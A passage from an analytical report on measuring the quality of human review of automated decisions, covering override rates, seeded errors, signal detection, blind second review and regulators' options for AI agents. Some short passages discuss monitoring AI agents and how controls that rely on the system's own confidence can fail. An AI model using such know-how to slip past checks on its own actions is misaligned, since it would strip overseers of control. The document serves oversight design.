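The error rate covers only households that receive benefits. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* reports that refusing an eligible family doesn't count as an error, and that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making benefits harder to get. A caseworker who isn't sure about a claim can avoid the risk of adding to the error rate by refusing it.

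*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) reports that SNAP caseloads fell by 10% between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose slightly. The law that introduced the new cost-sharing rule also made other changes to SNAP, so the fall alone is weak evidence that the rule is to blame, as some commentators believe. A state can also lower its error rate by enrolling more households whose benefits are easy to calculate, so the rule doesn't always reward a smaller program.

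FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, describes "enormous pressure on states" to lower their error rates. States are asking for more proof, making people renew their benefits more often and increasing their quality assurance reviews. More checking before payment may well prevent mistakes, but it also gives busy staff more reviews to do. These accounts describe pressure on states and caseworkers, but they don't show that quality control staff have gone back to hiding errors. The 2025 error rates can't show whether this has happened, because they mostly reflect how states worked before the law, as APHSA, the state agencies' association, notes in *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026).

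In 2015 the Inspector General advised USDA to consider having its own staff or a third party review the cases instead of relying on the states. The states would no longer directly control the findings, although the reviewers would still need evidence that the states hadn't selected. The change would also further separate the people who find mistakes from those who make them. According to U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates*, federal guidance already discourages contact between the two groups to prevent bias, but too much separation lets the same errors recur. Some states have had good results from telling caseworkers about general error patterns while keeping the reviews independent.

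## Indicators that measure the quality of review

In the SNAP program, state staff controlled both the files and the findings, so the reported error rate could fall while the errors remained. An agency that wants to know how many mistakes its reviewers catch needs figures that the reviewers and their managers can't easily manipulate.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of assessing human review. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that reviewers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. Or researchers can observe reviewers and measure how often they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it even if its reviewers catch no errors. The experiment gives evidence of how well reviewers perform, but it requires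 people trained in running such studies, its results may not apply to another office, and nobody has settled whether to repeat it after every software update or change of staff. Several other indicators fall between these two methods, because an office can calculate them from its ordinary work.

### Override rate

The override rate costs almost nothing to calculate, since the software already logs every change. It depends on the error prevalence e, the catch rate c, and the wrong-override rate w, which is the share of correct decisions that reviewers change by mistake:

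override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

A hypothetical office reviews 10,000 automated decisions, of which 300 (3%) are wrong. Its careful reviewers override 70% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the correct ones. They therefore make 210 good overrides and 97 bad ones, for an override rate of 3.1%.

Reviewers who never open a file and override 307 cases at random would have the same 3.1% override rate as the careful reviewers, but they would catch only about 9 of the 300 errors and overturn about 298 correct decisions. They would leave 589 wrong decisions, compared with 187 after careful review. That is nearly twice as many as with no review.

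The formula also shows why the Polish figure of 0.58% is hard to interpret. If caseworkers never wrongly overrode the software, the figure could mean that the software was wrong 1% of the time and they caught 58% of the mistakes, or that it was wrong 20% of the time and they caught 3%.

To interpret an override rate, an office needs a separate estimate of how often the machine is wrong. Ghanem, in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI in software security, recommends comparing the two and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That is right over many cases but not over a few. One of the careful reviewers would, by chance, go through 50 cases without an override about one time in five, but would almost never go through 300 without one.

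A high override rate doesn't prove quality either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out. If managers expect 3%, reviewers can reach it by making changes that don't matter, such as correcting the spelling of a street name. Better records make this easier to detect. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a standard format in which software records exactly what the reviewer changed in each override, and why. An auditor could then count only the overrides that altered an outcome. The format would also distinguish cases where a reviewer chose to abstain from cases that timed out.

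AI companies have begun to publish a similar figure about their own work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), OpenAI has reported how often its staff had to intervene when AI agents carried out research tasks. The rate doesn't measure whether the staff understood the code, since they may have just seen that it had failed and told the agent to try again. The company also hasn't said what rate would lead it to limit automation.

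### Seeded errors

Seeded errors make the catch rate easy to calculate, because the office knows how many mistakes it planted and can count how many reviewers corrected. In a benefits office, a senior caseworker might copy a real claim, change the names, attach the wrong year's tax record and let the software propose a refusal. Someone has to make sure that the test case doesn't send out a letter or stop a payment. If each case takes half an hour to write and ten minutes to review, 100 cases take about 67 hours.

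Airports have tested screeners this way for years, using a method called threat image projection. As a bag goes through the X-ray machine, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture on the screen and records whether the screener spots it. Many countries require the method. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate have to take extra training and pass a test before they can go back to work.

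The threats that airports plant in X-ray images can be unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images from one European airport, where screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. The raters judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some objects appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide one. The raters judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

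Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how many real ones the screeners would find. For example, if reviewers recognise a third of the seeded errors as plants and always catch those, but catch only 55% of the rest, they score 70%. The scores can still be useful for comparisons. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that screeners who do well on planted threats also do well on a separate certification test.

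The lesson from the trays and bags for a benefits office is to put the mistake in a complicated real file rather than alone in a thin one. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and changing them regularly, because an adversary who learns them can adapt. An office has a simpler reason to do the same, since reviewers who sit together will soon tell each other about a test file with a made-up address.

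Chance limits what a small number of seeded errors can show. If reviewers catch 70 out of 100, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.09

so the true catch rate is probably between 61% and 79%. Narrowing that to three percentage points either way would take about 900 seeded errors. For one reviewer who catches 7 out of 10, the range runs from about 35% to 93%. An office can therefore measure a department this way, but it should be very slow to rank or punish individuals. Airport screeners see far more images than a caseworker sees claims, which makes individual scores more practical there.

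When an office tests reviewers with planted errors, the kinds of error it plants matter as much as the number. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten research papers. All the systems had trouble noticing when something was missing from a paper, and seven of the errors were found by none of them. The paper warns that real errors may differ from planted ones and that some kinds may be much more common than others. An office that knows how common each kind is can weight its test results to match. For example, if reviewers catch 90% of wrong sums and 40% of missing documents, they score 65% on a test with equal numbers of each. If missing documents make up four-fifths of the real mistakes and wrong sums the rest, the weighted catch rate is 50%.

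To check whether seeded errors resemble the machine's own, Ghanem divides the reviewers' miss rate on the machine's mistakes by their miss rate on the seeded ones. If reviewers miss 60% of the machine's mistakes and 30% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 2. Either the seeded errors are too easy, or the reviewers are prone to the same mistakes as the machine, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty tax record. This check is expensive because finding the machine's own mistakes takes a separate audit.

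Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. In a month with 3,000 cases and 90 real errors, 100 planted ones raise the share of wrong decisions from 3% to about 6%. People find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, which is one reason airports use the method. Claimants benefit if reviewers become more alert, but the score will then be higher than the catch rate in an office that plants no errors.

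Managers can inflate the catch rate, the share of planted errors that reviewers find, by choosing easy errors, warning staff before a test or deciding afterwards that a missed error was "debatable". Someone outside the department should therefore write the test cases and record the correct answers in advance. That person should also add the cases before the software sorts the claims, because a planted error that ends up in a "triage" pile nobody reads shows that the office has relabelled some of its decisions as triage.

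### Combining catches and wrong overrides

A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. The catch rate therefore needs the wrong-override rate beside it, and psychologists have a standard way to combine the two. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to raise the alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The usual measure of ability is

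d′ = z(c) − z(w)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.5 and z(1%) is about −2.3. The careful reviewers score 0.5 + 2.3, or about 2.9 before rounding each part. The random reviewers score 0, because they are as likely to override a correct decision as a wrong one.

The table adds two more groups of reviewers to the invented office. Reluctant reviewers override a decision only when they are certain, and suspicious reviewers override one whenever they have a doubt.

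| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Override rate | d′ | Wrong decisions left (300 without review) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 1% | 3.1% | 2.9 | 187 |
| Reluctant | 40% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.8 | 190 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 5.8% | 8.3% | 2.9 | 593 |
| Random | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0 | 589 |

The reluctant reviewers do about as well as the careful ones, though they override less than half as often. The suspicious reviewers are just as good at telling right decisions from wrong ones, but they leave as much damage as the random ones, because correct decisions are so common that overturning even a small share of them creates many errors. A high d′ is necessary for good review but doesn't guarantee it. An office should also publish c and w, and decide which kind of mistake is worse. If a wrongful refusal makes someone lose their home and a wrongful payment costs the office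 £50, reviewers may be right to be suspicious of refusals.

The distinction between missing errors and rejecting correct work matters when an office changes what reviewers see. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by language models that were checking other AI systems' work. Longer accounts of how the work had been done did not make the models miss more errors, but they made some models reject more correct work. Accuracy alone could not show what had changed. The study tested models, not people, but an office that added explanations to its reviewers' screens could have the same problem.

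d′ has a technical weakness as well. It assumes that wrong decisions vary as much in how suspicious they look as correct ones do. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this by asking 31 professional screeners to work normally and then to flag bags more readily. Their d′ fell when they flagged more, although their ability had presumably not changed. A related measure stayed constant:

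d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(c) − s × z(w)]

Here s is the spread of the harmless cases divided by the spread of the dangerous ones. When s = 1, the formula gives d′. A further experiment with 124 screeners gave an s of about 0.5, perhaps because prohibited items range from obvious to nearly invisible. Sterchi and colleagues advise reporting d_a, calculated with s = 0.5, alongside d′.

With s = 0.5, the careful, reluctant and suspicious reviewers score 2.1, 1.6 and 2.6, so they no longer look equally able, as they did by d′. Benefit errors also range from obvious to subtle, but there is no particular reason to expect s to be the same for them. Small differences in either score mean little compared with a large gap between reviewers and chance.

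Measuring the wrong-override rate also takes many cases. In a test with 100 correct decisions, one wrong override gives the careful reviewers a d′ of 2.9, and three give them 2.4. With none, d′ has no finite value, because z(0) is minus infinity. In ordinary work, w takes less work to measure than c. An auditor can find every wrong override by rereading the 307 overridden files, whereas missed errors are scattered among the 9,693 decisions that reviewers accepted.

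### Time, caseload and the records a reviewer opens

Review time is easy to record and exposes the worst cases, since a doctor can't judge a claim in 1.2 seconds. But once a review is long enough to be plausible, time is a poor guide to its quality. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked whether claims met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the other side doesn't respond. With an AI assistant, reviewers checked most requirements 24% to 34% faster and made fewer mistakes, including 62% fewer about the balance of the debt. An inspector who looked only at review time might have concluded that the reviews had got worse.

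Average review time can also hide very short reviews. If reviewers spend ten seconds on 60% of cases and 20 minutes on the rest, the average is about eight minutes. It is more useful to measure the share of reviews that are shorter than the time it takes to read the file, and how that share changes as the queue grows. Ghanem suggests tracking the length of the queue and comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs.

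Reviewers can inflate their logged review times by leaving a file open during lunch. Payroll records are harder to manipulate. If five people each have 120 hours a month for review and the office reports 9,000 reviews a month, the average review took at most four minutes, even if the log shows a longer time. The same calculation reveals inflated review counts when the resulting average is implausibly short.

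Which sources a reviewer opened may be a better indicator of review quality than how long they stayed open. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check briefs, each containing nine figures, against companies' official filings. In one condition, the reviewer was told that 3% of the briefs contained an error when the true share was 30%. It checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it was told the true share, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Across the experiment's three conditions, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where it had not looked up such a line.

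For each type of decision, an office could list the documents that would reveal the most common mistakes and report how often reviewers opened them. A reviewer who never opened the tax record can't have noticed that it was from the wrong year. Opening a document doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will spot the mistake, and a few participants in the coding-agent experiment had evidence of a defect on the screen without recognising it. Staff who know about the list can also click through it without reading, so this measure works best for finding inadequate reviews, not for certifying good ones.

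### A judgement before the machine's answer

An office can measure how much the software influences reviewers by hiding the software's proposal until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The reviewer reads the file, enters "approve" or "refuse", then sees the proposal and makes a final choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this order, and Ghanem would track both the share of decisions with a recorded first judgement and how often that judgement differs from the software's proposal.

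Suppose reviewers record their own answer in 400 randomly chosen cases before seeing the software's. They disagree with the software in 40 cases, and after seeing its answer they switch to it in 30. An independent check finds that their first answer was right in 10 of those 30 and wrong in 20. Seeing the software's answer therefore created 10 errors and prevented 20, so it helped on balance. If it had created 20 errors and prevented 10, the office would have direct evidence of automation bias, which the override rate can't provide.

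Reviewing cases without seeing the software's proposal uses up the time that the software was supposed to save. At ten minutes a case, 400 cases take 67 hours, so a random sample is more realistic than the whole caseload. The method can also fail without anyone noticing if the screen reveals the software's proposal, for example through a coloured label or a queue sorted by risk score. If the office sends reviewers only the claims that the software has marked for refusal, they know the proposal before they open the file.

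Reviewers in a hurry can enter the most common outcome as their first judgement every time, then switch to the machine's answer. An auditor can spot this because they would appear to disagree with the machine often but almost always give way. Asking for a one-line reason with the first judgement makes this shortcut harder, but still possible.

The order probably matters, since Ghanem cites experiments in which people relied less on a machine when they had to commit to a view first. Ghanem also hypothesizes that committing to a view first makes reviewers miss fewer of the machine's errors in daily work, but this is untested.

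### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another qualified person decides a sample of cases again without seeing the software's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include accepted proposals as well as overrides, because rechecking only the overrides would find mistaken overrides but not the software's errors that the first reviewer missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes auditing a sample of agreements for this reason, and asking reviewers for written reasons whether they agree or disagree.

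The overrides alone reveal how much good the review does, in errors removed per decision:

net benefit = e × c − (1 − e) × w

A second reader would find that 210 of the careful reviewers' 307 overrides were right and 97 were wrong, so their review removed a net 113 errors, or 1.13 per 100 decisions. Of the random reviewers' overrides, 9 would be right and 298 wrong. About 50 hours of rereading would show a clear difference between two departments with the same override rate.

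Missed errors take more work to find. Among the careful reviewers' 9,693 accepted decisions, 90 are wrong, or 0.9%. If the reviewers had approved everything, 3% would be wrong. A random sample of 500 accepted files would contain about five errors in the careful office and 15 in the careless one, which is usually enough of a difference to tell the offices apart. Estimating the 0.9% error rate to within 0.3 percentage points would take almost 4,000 files. At ten minutes each, that is about 650 hours, so few offices could do this for every type of decision.

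The same arithmetic applies to an office that finds no errors. Lijo points out that it takes about 3/q clean audits in a row to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below q. For a rate of 1%, that is about 300 audits. Twenty clean audits show only that the error rate is probably below 14%.

A second reviewer can also be wrong. If second reviewers find only 80% of the mistakes in a sample, a true error rate of 3% will look like 2.4%. An office can estimate the share they find by planting errors in their queue too. Blind review doesn't help when both reviewers read the same incomplete file, as federal SNAP reviewers often did, so some second reviews should include a call to the claimant or a check against independent data.

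For some decisions, nobody can say what the right answer was. Langer and colleagues raise this problem for fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Poland's jobseeker profiles had the same problem, because nobody had established what a correct profile was. Even then, having two reviewers decide the same cases blind can show how often qualified people agree. If they agree in only 70% of cases, a reviewer's disagreement with the software is weak evidence that either was wrong, and the office should clarify the rule before it measures anyone's catch rate.

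An office can game a second review mainly by choosing the sample, letting the second reader learn the first decision, or disputing only the unfavourable findings. An outside body can draw the sample from everything the software produced, rather than from the office's own list of decisions, so that it also covers outcomes the office relabelled.

### Reversals on appeal

Appeals give the office a second opinion at no extra cost. But the platforms' figures showed that the reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals and how easy it is to appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also warns against judging an appeal system by the number of appeals people file.

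A reversed decision is more useful as a case to investigate. The appeal file shows what changed the outcome, so an office can check whether the first reviewer already had that evidence. If 40 refusals are overturned, 25 of them because of documents that claimants sent in later, the first reviewers could have avoided at most 15. For those 15, the log shows who reviewed the case, for how long and which documents they opened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a similar proposal, in which AI companies would trace known defects back to the human and automated review they had received and record how long each defect went unnoticed, with serious ones listed separately.

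An office can lower its reversal rate by conceding appeals it is likely to lose before there is a ruling, so it should count concessions as reversals. It can also attribute a reversal to "new evidence" when the original decision was simply wrong. Someone from outside the office should read a few of those cases to check whether the evidence was really new.

### Withholding review at random

The most direct way to find out what review achieves is to leave it out of some cases and compare the results. An office picks decisions at random, sends half of them to reviewers and lets the software's answer stand in the other half. Auditors who don't know which half a case belongs to then check the final decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, and this kind of trial tests whether review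 does that.

In the invented office, 3% of unreviewed decisions would be wrong, compared with 1.9% of those that the careful reviewers saw. Reliably detecting that difference takes about 2,900 audited cases in each group, or close to 1,000 hours of work. Blind second review of 307 overrides shows the same net benefit with a twentieth of the work, so a trial is worthwhile only for effects that don't appear in the override log. For example, Polish caseworkers who disagreed with the algorithm sometimes changed the answers they fed into it, so an audit of their overrides would have missed much of their influence. Review may also delay payments, prevent or provoke complaints, or make the people who maintain the software less careful because they assume that someone will check.

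Lijo divides the time that a shortcut saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. If skipping review saves ten minutes a case and lets through 1.13 more errors per 100 cases, the office saves about 15 hours of work for each additional error. Review is worth the time if a wrong decision does more than 15 hours' worth of damage, counting the claimant's time and trouble as well as the office's. That is probably true of a wrongful refusal of rent support but not of a reminder letter sent a week early.

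An office can't run this trial on decisions that legally require a person, and it shouldn't run it where a mistake could cost someone their income. The trial suits minor decisions that are easy to reverse, such as how high a post appears in a feed. The office should immediately correct any errors that the auditors find. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are in the trial, because they could cheat by reviewing those cases with unusual care. A manager might also show that review adds nothing to trivial decisions and then cut it for serious ones, which the trial would not justify.

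### What working organisations have tried

Threat image projection has by far the longest record of routine use, and regulators attach consequences to its scores. Second reviews of cervical smears, mortgages and SNAP cases are also common, although the second reviewer often knows the first result. Most of the other indicators are proposals or come from laboratory studies. Ghanem gives a measure for each condition for real review but reports no experiment, and Lijo tested an AI reviewer. There seems to be no published case of a welfare office or lender measuring how many seeded errors its reviewers catch, or withholding review at random.

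Interest in such tests is growing. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for using AI agents in drug trials, treats human review as a safeguard that needs validation, including when it happens and how it fails. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls for tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their own organisation to judge independently. The EDPS warns that adding a person doesn't by itself improve outcomes, and mentions audits after the decision as one place for human judgement. None of the three sets a catch rate for reviewers to reach.

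To start cheaply, an office could reread a sample of overrides and accepted decisions, plant a few dozen errors a month, and compare its review counts with its payroll. Each check has weaknesses, but cheating on all three at once is difficult.

| Indicator | Empty or hurried reviews | Inflated review counts | Decisions relabelled as something else | Overrides made for show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
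| Override rate | Only if it stays near zero over hundreds of cases | No | No | No |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | Yes | Yes, if batch approvals let the errors through | Yes, if planted before the software sorts the cases | No |
| d′, with c and w | Yes | Same as seeded errors | Same as seeded errors | Yes |
| Review time from the log | Only extreme cases | Sometimes | No | No |
| Paid hours per review | Only extreme cases | Yes | No | No |
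| Records opened | Yes, until staff learn to click through them | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Judgement before the machine's answer | Yes, if caused by deference to the machine | No | No | Sometimes |
| Blind second review | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the sample covers everything the software produced | Yes |
| Reversals on appeal | Sometimes | No | Only if people can appeal against the relabelled outcomes | Only if the people affected appeal |
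| Review withheld at random | Yes | Yes | Only if the trial includes the relabelled outcomes | Yes |

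## Whether to keep, change or drop review targets

Until offices use such indicators, most regulators will have little except review counts. They could keep a minimum review rate, make organisations prove that their reviews are real, or stop requiring a person in each decision.

### The case for a minimum

A minimum review rate forces an organisation to pay for reviewers. If an agency must review 10% of its 10,000 decisions, and a proper review takes 30 minutes, it needs 500 hours of qualified time. When managers want to cut those hours, the head of the review team can point to the rule. US Bank had no such rule, and it capped its alerts to match its small number of investigators.

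If there is no minimum, review can also dwindle without anyone deciding to end it. Review shrank at the software firm that set out to double its output, though quality did not drop suddenly. But programmers usually notice when code breaks, while a benefits office may never hear about a wrongful refusal.

However, doctors can meet a minimum with empty reviews, as they did at Cigna. Such a rule may be worse than no rule, because it leads patients and courts to believe that a doctor has looked at the case, when they would otherwise ask why no doctor had.

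This is a good argument against targets that set only a percentage, especially a high one. It is weaker against the American rules on cervical smears and mortgages, which set a minimum of 10% and also specify how to choose the cases.

A low minimum, however, leaves most people's cases unreviewed. The EDPS warns that reviewers who check samples often find an error only after it has done harm, and that a system may fail one group of people without anyone noticing. If 2% of claimants are seasonal workers, a random sample of 500 files contains about ten of them, too few to reveal much. The EDPS suggests raising the sampling rate where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. Even then, a sample mainly shows how well the system works, so people whose cases aren't sampled still need an appeal that a person reads.

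### Presuming that the software decided

Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should act as if the system were deciding alone and set up effective oversight. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final choice between custody and rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. Under the presumption, the force would have had to treat the ratings as decisions, despite the officers' formal authority.

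This presumption is attractive because an organisation couldn't escape its duties by adding a token reviewer, so it would have no reason to pay for one. However, the EDPS addressed this advice to the organisations that run such systems, and stated that it was not interpreting the law. Each organisation would therefore judge for itself whether its staff rely heavily on the software. To have much effect, the presumption would need to be law, with a defined trigger and a way to rebut it, as in Colorado.

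Choosing the trigger is difficult. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed VioGén's recommendation in 95% of cases, but agreement alone doesn't show that they did so without thinking. Suppose a law presumed automation whenever reviewers agreed with the software more than 95% of the time. An office with 10,000 decisions and 98% agreement could avoid the presumption by overriding 300 more. If the office picked those 300 at random and the software was right 97% of the time, about 291 of the overrides would turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

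A safer trigger is one that reviewers can't produce themselves, such as whether they saw the recommendation before they decided. The organisation could then rebut the presumption with evidence. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, lists the controls that persuaded an Austrian court that decisions were not solely automated. They included training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely scrutinising the results, keeping records and discussing the outcome with the person concerned. Most of these leave documents, which an organisation can produce without much thought. A catch rate would show whether the training worked, since a certificate only shows that an adviser attended.

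The effect also depends on what happens to a decision once it counts as automated. The British reform removed most of the reason for organisations to avoid that classification, but Shoosmiths points out that the reason remains for decisions using sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The presumption matters most in cases like these, where organisations will dispute the classification because it can lead to a ban.

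### Proving that oversight works before adopting a system

The presumption still relies on better human review as the remedy. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that people can provide it. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen require a person to keep discretion, including Canada's directive on automated decisions and the documents behind several American risk scores for courts and child welfare. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but Green found that none of these defined it precisely. Colorado's rules have since gone further by setting conditions on time, authority and other information.

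Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that they assume people can oversee software, which most of the evidence contradicts. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores to detain people who were recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. People thus failed both by deferring to the software and by overriding it. Green also mentions an exception, an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The evidence therefore doesn't show that people can't oversee software, but an agency shouldn't assume that its own staff can.

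The other flaw is that a human overseer makes a bad system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people operating it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, even though the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. No review target would have helped much, because the department had chosen such an inaccurate tool.

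Green would therefore make agencies justify a system before they use it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would ask how much individual judgement the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is. Software could make most decisions that need little judgement, provided the algorithm is reliable. People would decide alone when a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. In the remaining cases, people would keep deciding without the algorithm unless research showed that it helped them.

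Any plan for human oversight would need evidence too. Researchers would test how ordinary people work with the algorithm, then how practitioners do, and the agency would keep monitoring after launch. It would publish all this in a report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology.

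Reviewing proposed systems allows more time for each review than checking individual decisions, because there are far fewer systems. If a council can spend 200 hours a year on oversight, it could give six seconds to each of 120,000 automated decisions or 20 hours to each of ten proposed systems. Councillors can also reject a system outright, while a caseworker can only correct its mistakes one at a time.

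### Could the proof become a formality?

An agency that wants a particular system has a reason to produce favourable evidence. If oversight achieves nothing and the agency tries five versions of the experiment, the chance that at least one shows a benefit at the usual 5% significance level is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

With 20 versions it is 64%. The agency then needs only to publish the one that worked.

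Even an honest test can mislead. If caseworkers catch 70% of errors when they have ten minutes a file, that is little evidence of how many they will catch in an office that later gives them three. New software or new staff can also make the evidence outdated. This kind of paperwork has discouraging precedents. At US Bank, for example, the employee in charge of the software wrote its validation report and a colleague signed it.

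The public approval could also become a formality. If a council has approved all 30 systems put before it, the agencies may have proposed only good systems, or the councillors may have skimmed the reports. A caseworker's low override rate is ambiguous in the same way. Councillors without technical staff would depend on the agency's own account, much as federal SNAP reviewers depended on the states' files.

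Several conditions would make the proof harder to fake. An outside body could register each experiment before it starts and publish every result. The agency could commit in advance to a minimum catch rate. The agency's approval could expire after two years, or as soon as it gave reviewers less time per case than they had in the test. Unlike a review rate alone, this time condition would require the agency to employ enough reviewers, which an inspector could check against the payroll.

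Green accepts that algorithms can predict some things more accurately than officials do, so if an agency spends a year proving that its oversight works before using the software, people may suffer from mistakes the software would have avoided. The full procedure therefore suits refusals of benefits better than reminder letters. It also won't reveal that the software used the wrong year's tax record in a particular claimant's case, so somebody still has to look at the file when she complains.

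### Holding the firm responsible for results

Some financial regulators have begun to doubt that a person can take part in every decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, and the Bank of England suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability.

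When the Bank of England (2026) held discussions with firms in February, several participants challenged the idea of a human in the loop, mainly for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar view from its advisory group, that the arrangement may become "increasingly strained".

The clearest public statement came from Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June (Breeden, 2026). She said AI progress was speeding up, with the length of software task that the latest models could complete doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four by 2024. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that she called relying on a person for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". According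 to the law firm Burges Salmon, she added that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed".

Approving every step an agent takes is difficult in practice. TechInformed, reporting on an FSB draft from June, writes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. A person who spent 30 seconds approving each of 300 steps would spend two and a half hours on one task, which is probably longer than many of the tasks would take them unaided.

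The draft proposes 12 practices for financial institutions, and the FSB (2026) invited comments on it until July. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB recommends that people set an agent's limits instead of approving its individual decisions, and expects other AI systems to eventually monitor the agents and alert staff. The institution and its managers remain accountable. The FSB told participants at an outreach event that the practices are a reference for boards and don't create an international standard.

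Holding firms accountable for results has an advantage over setting review targets. If a firm must pay for each wrongful refusal, it gains nothing by calling the refusal "triage" or adding a doctor who signs without reading. It can also put its reviewers where they catch the most errors. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre on 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. If reviewers follow the company's interests, it makes sense to change those interests by making the company pay for wrongful refusals.

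However, someone has to discover the bad results. In the invented office, skipping review saved ten minutes a case and let through 1.13 more errors per 100 cases. If a reviewer costs £30 an hour, the firm saves £500 per 100 cases, or about £440 for each additional error. If only one victim in 20 proves the mistake, review is cheaper only when the firm expects to pay more than about £8,850 for each proven error.

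Accountability works best where losses are visible and fall on the firm, as when a trading program makes a bad bet. It works poorly when a rejected borrower never learns the reason. It can also bring back a target in another form, as it did under SNAP, where states had to answer for their results and some hid their errors.

Review counts may also return as a defence for senior managers. In a 2024 speech, Breeden asked where AI might decide alone and where a person should be in the loop. Slaughter and May, another law firm, took the speech as a hint that guidance might follow on the "reasonable steps" senior managers should take. A manager who has to show reasonable steps after something goes wrong will want a record of them, and a log of 50,000 completed reviews is easy to produce.

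Respondents to the FSB's consultation raised a different objection. Shankar S, an individual respondent, pointed out that the draft often relies on the system itself to trigger human intervention, for example when its confidence score is low. A system that gives its wrong answers high confidence scores would then never trigger it. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* warns of "correlated control failure", because institutions may depend on the same models for their checks as for their business.

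By October 2026 the FSB was emphasising human approval more strongly. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that it wanted firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must ask a person. This seems better than requiring approval for every step or for none, as long as the triggers depend on facts outside the agent's control, such as the size of a payment. A firm could still split a large payment into small ones to avoid the trigger, so auditors would have to check the total.

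### Making an audit harder to game

All these proposals need someone to measure how well people oversee the software, and organisations will try to influence any number that matters. How easily they can do so depends partly on how a regulator collects the number.

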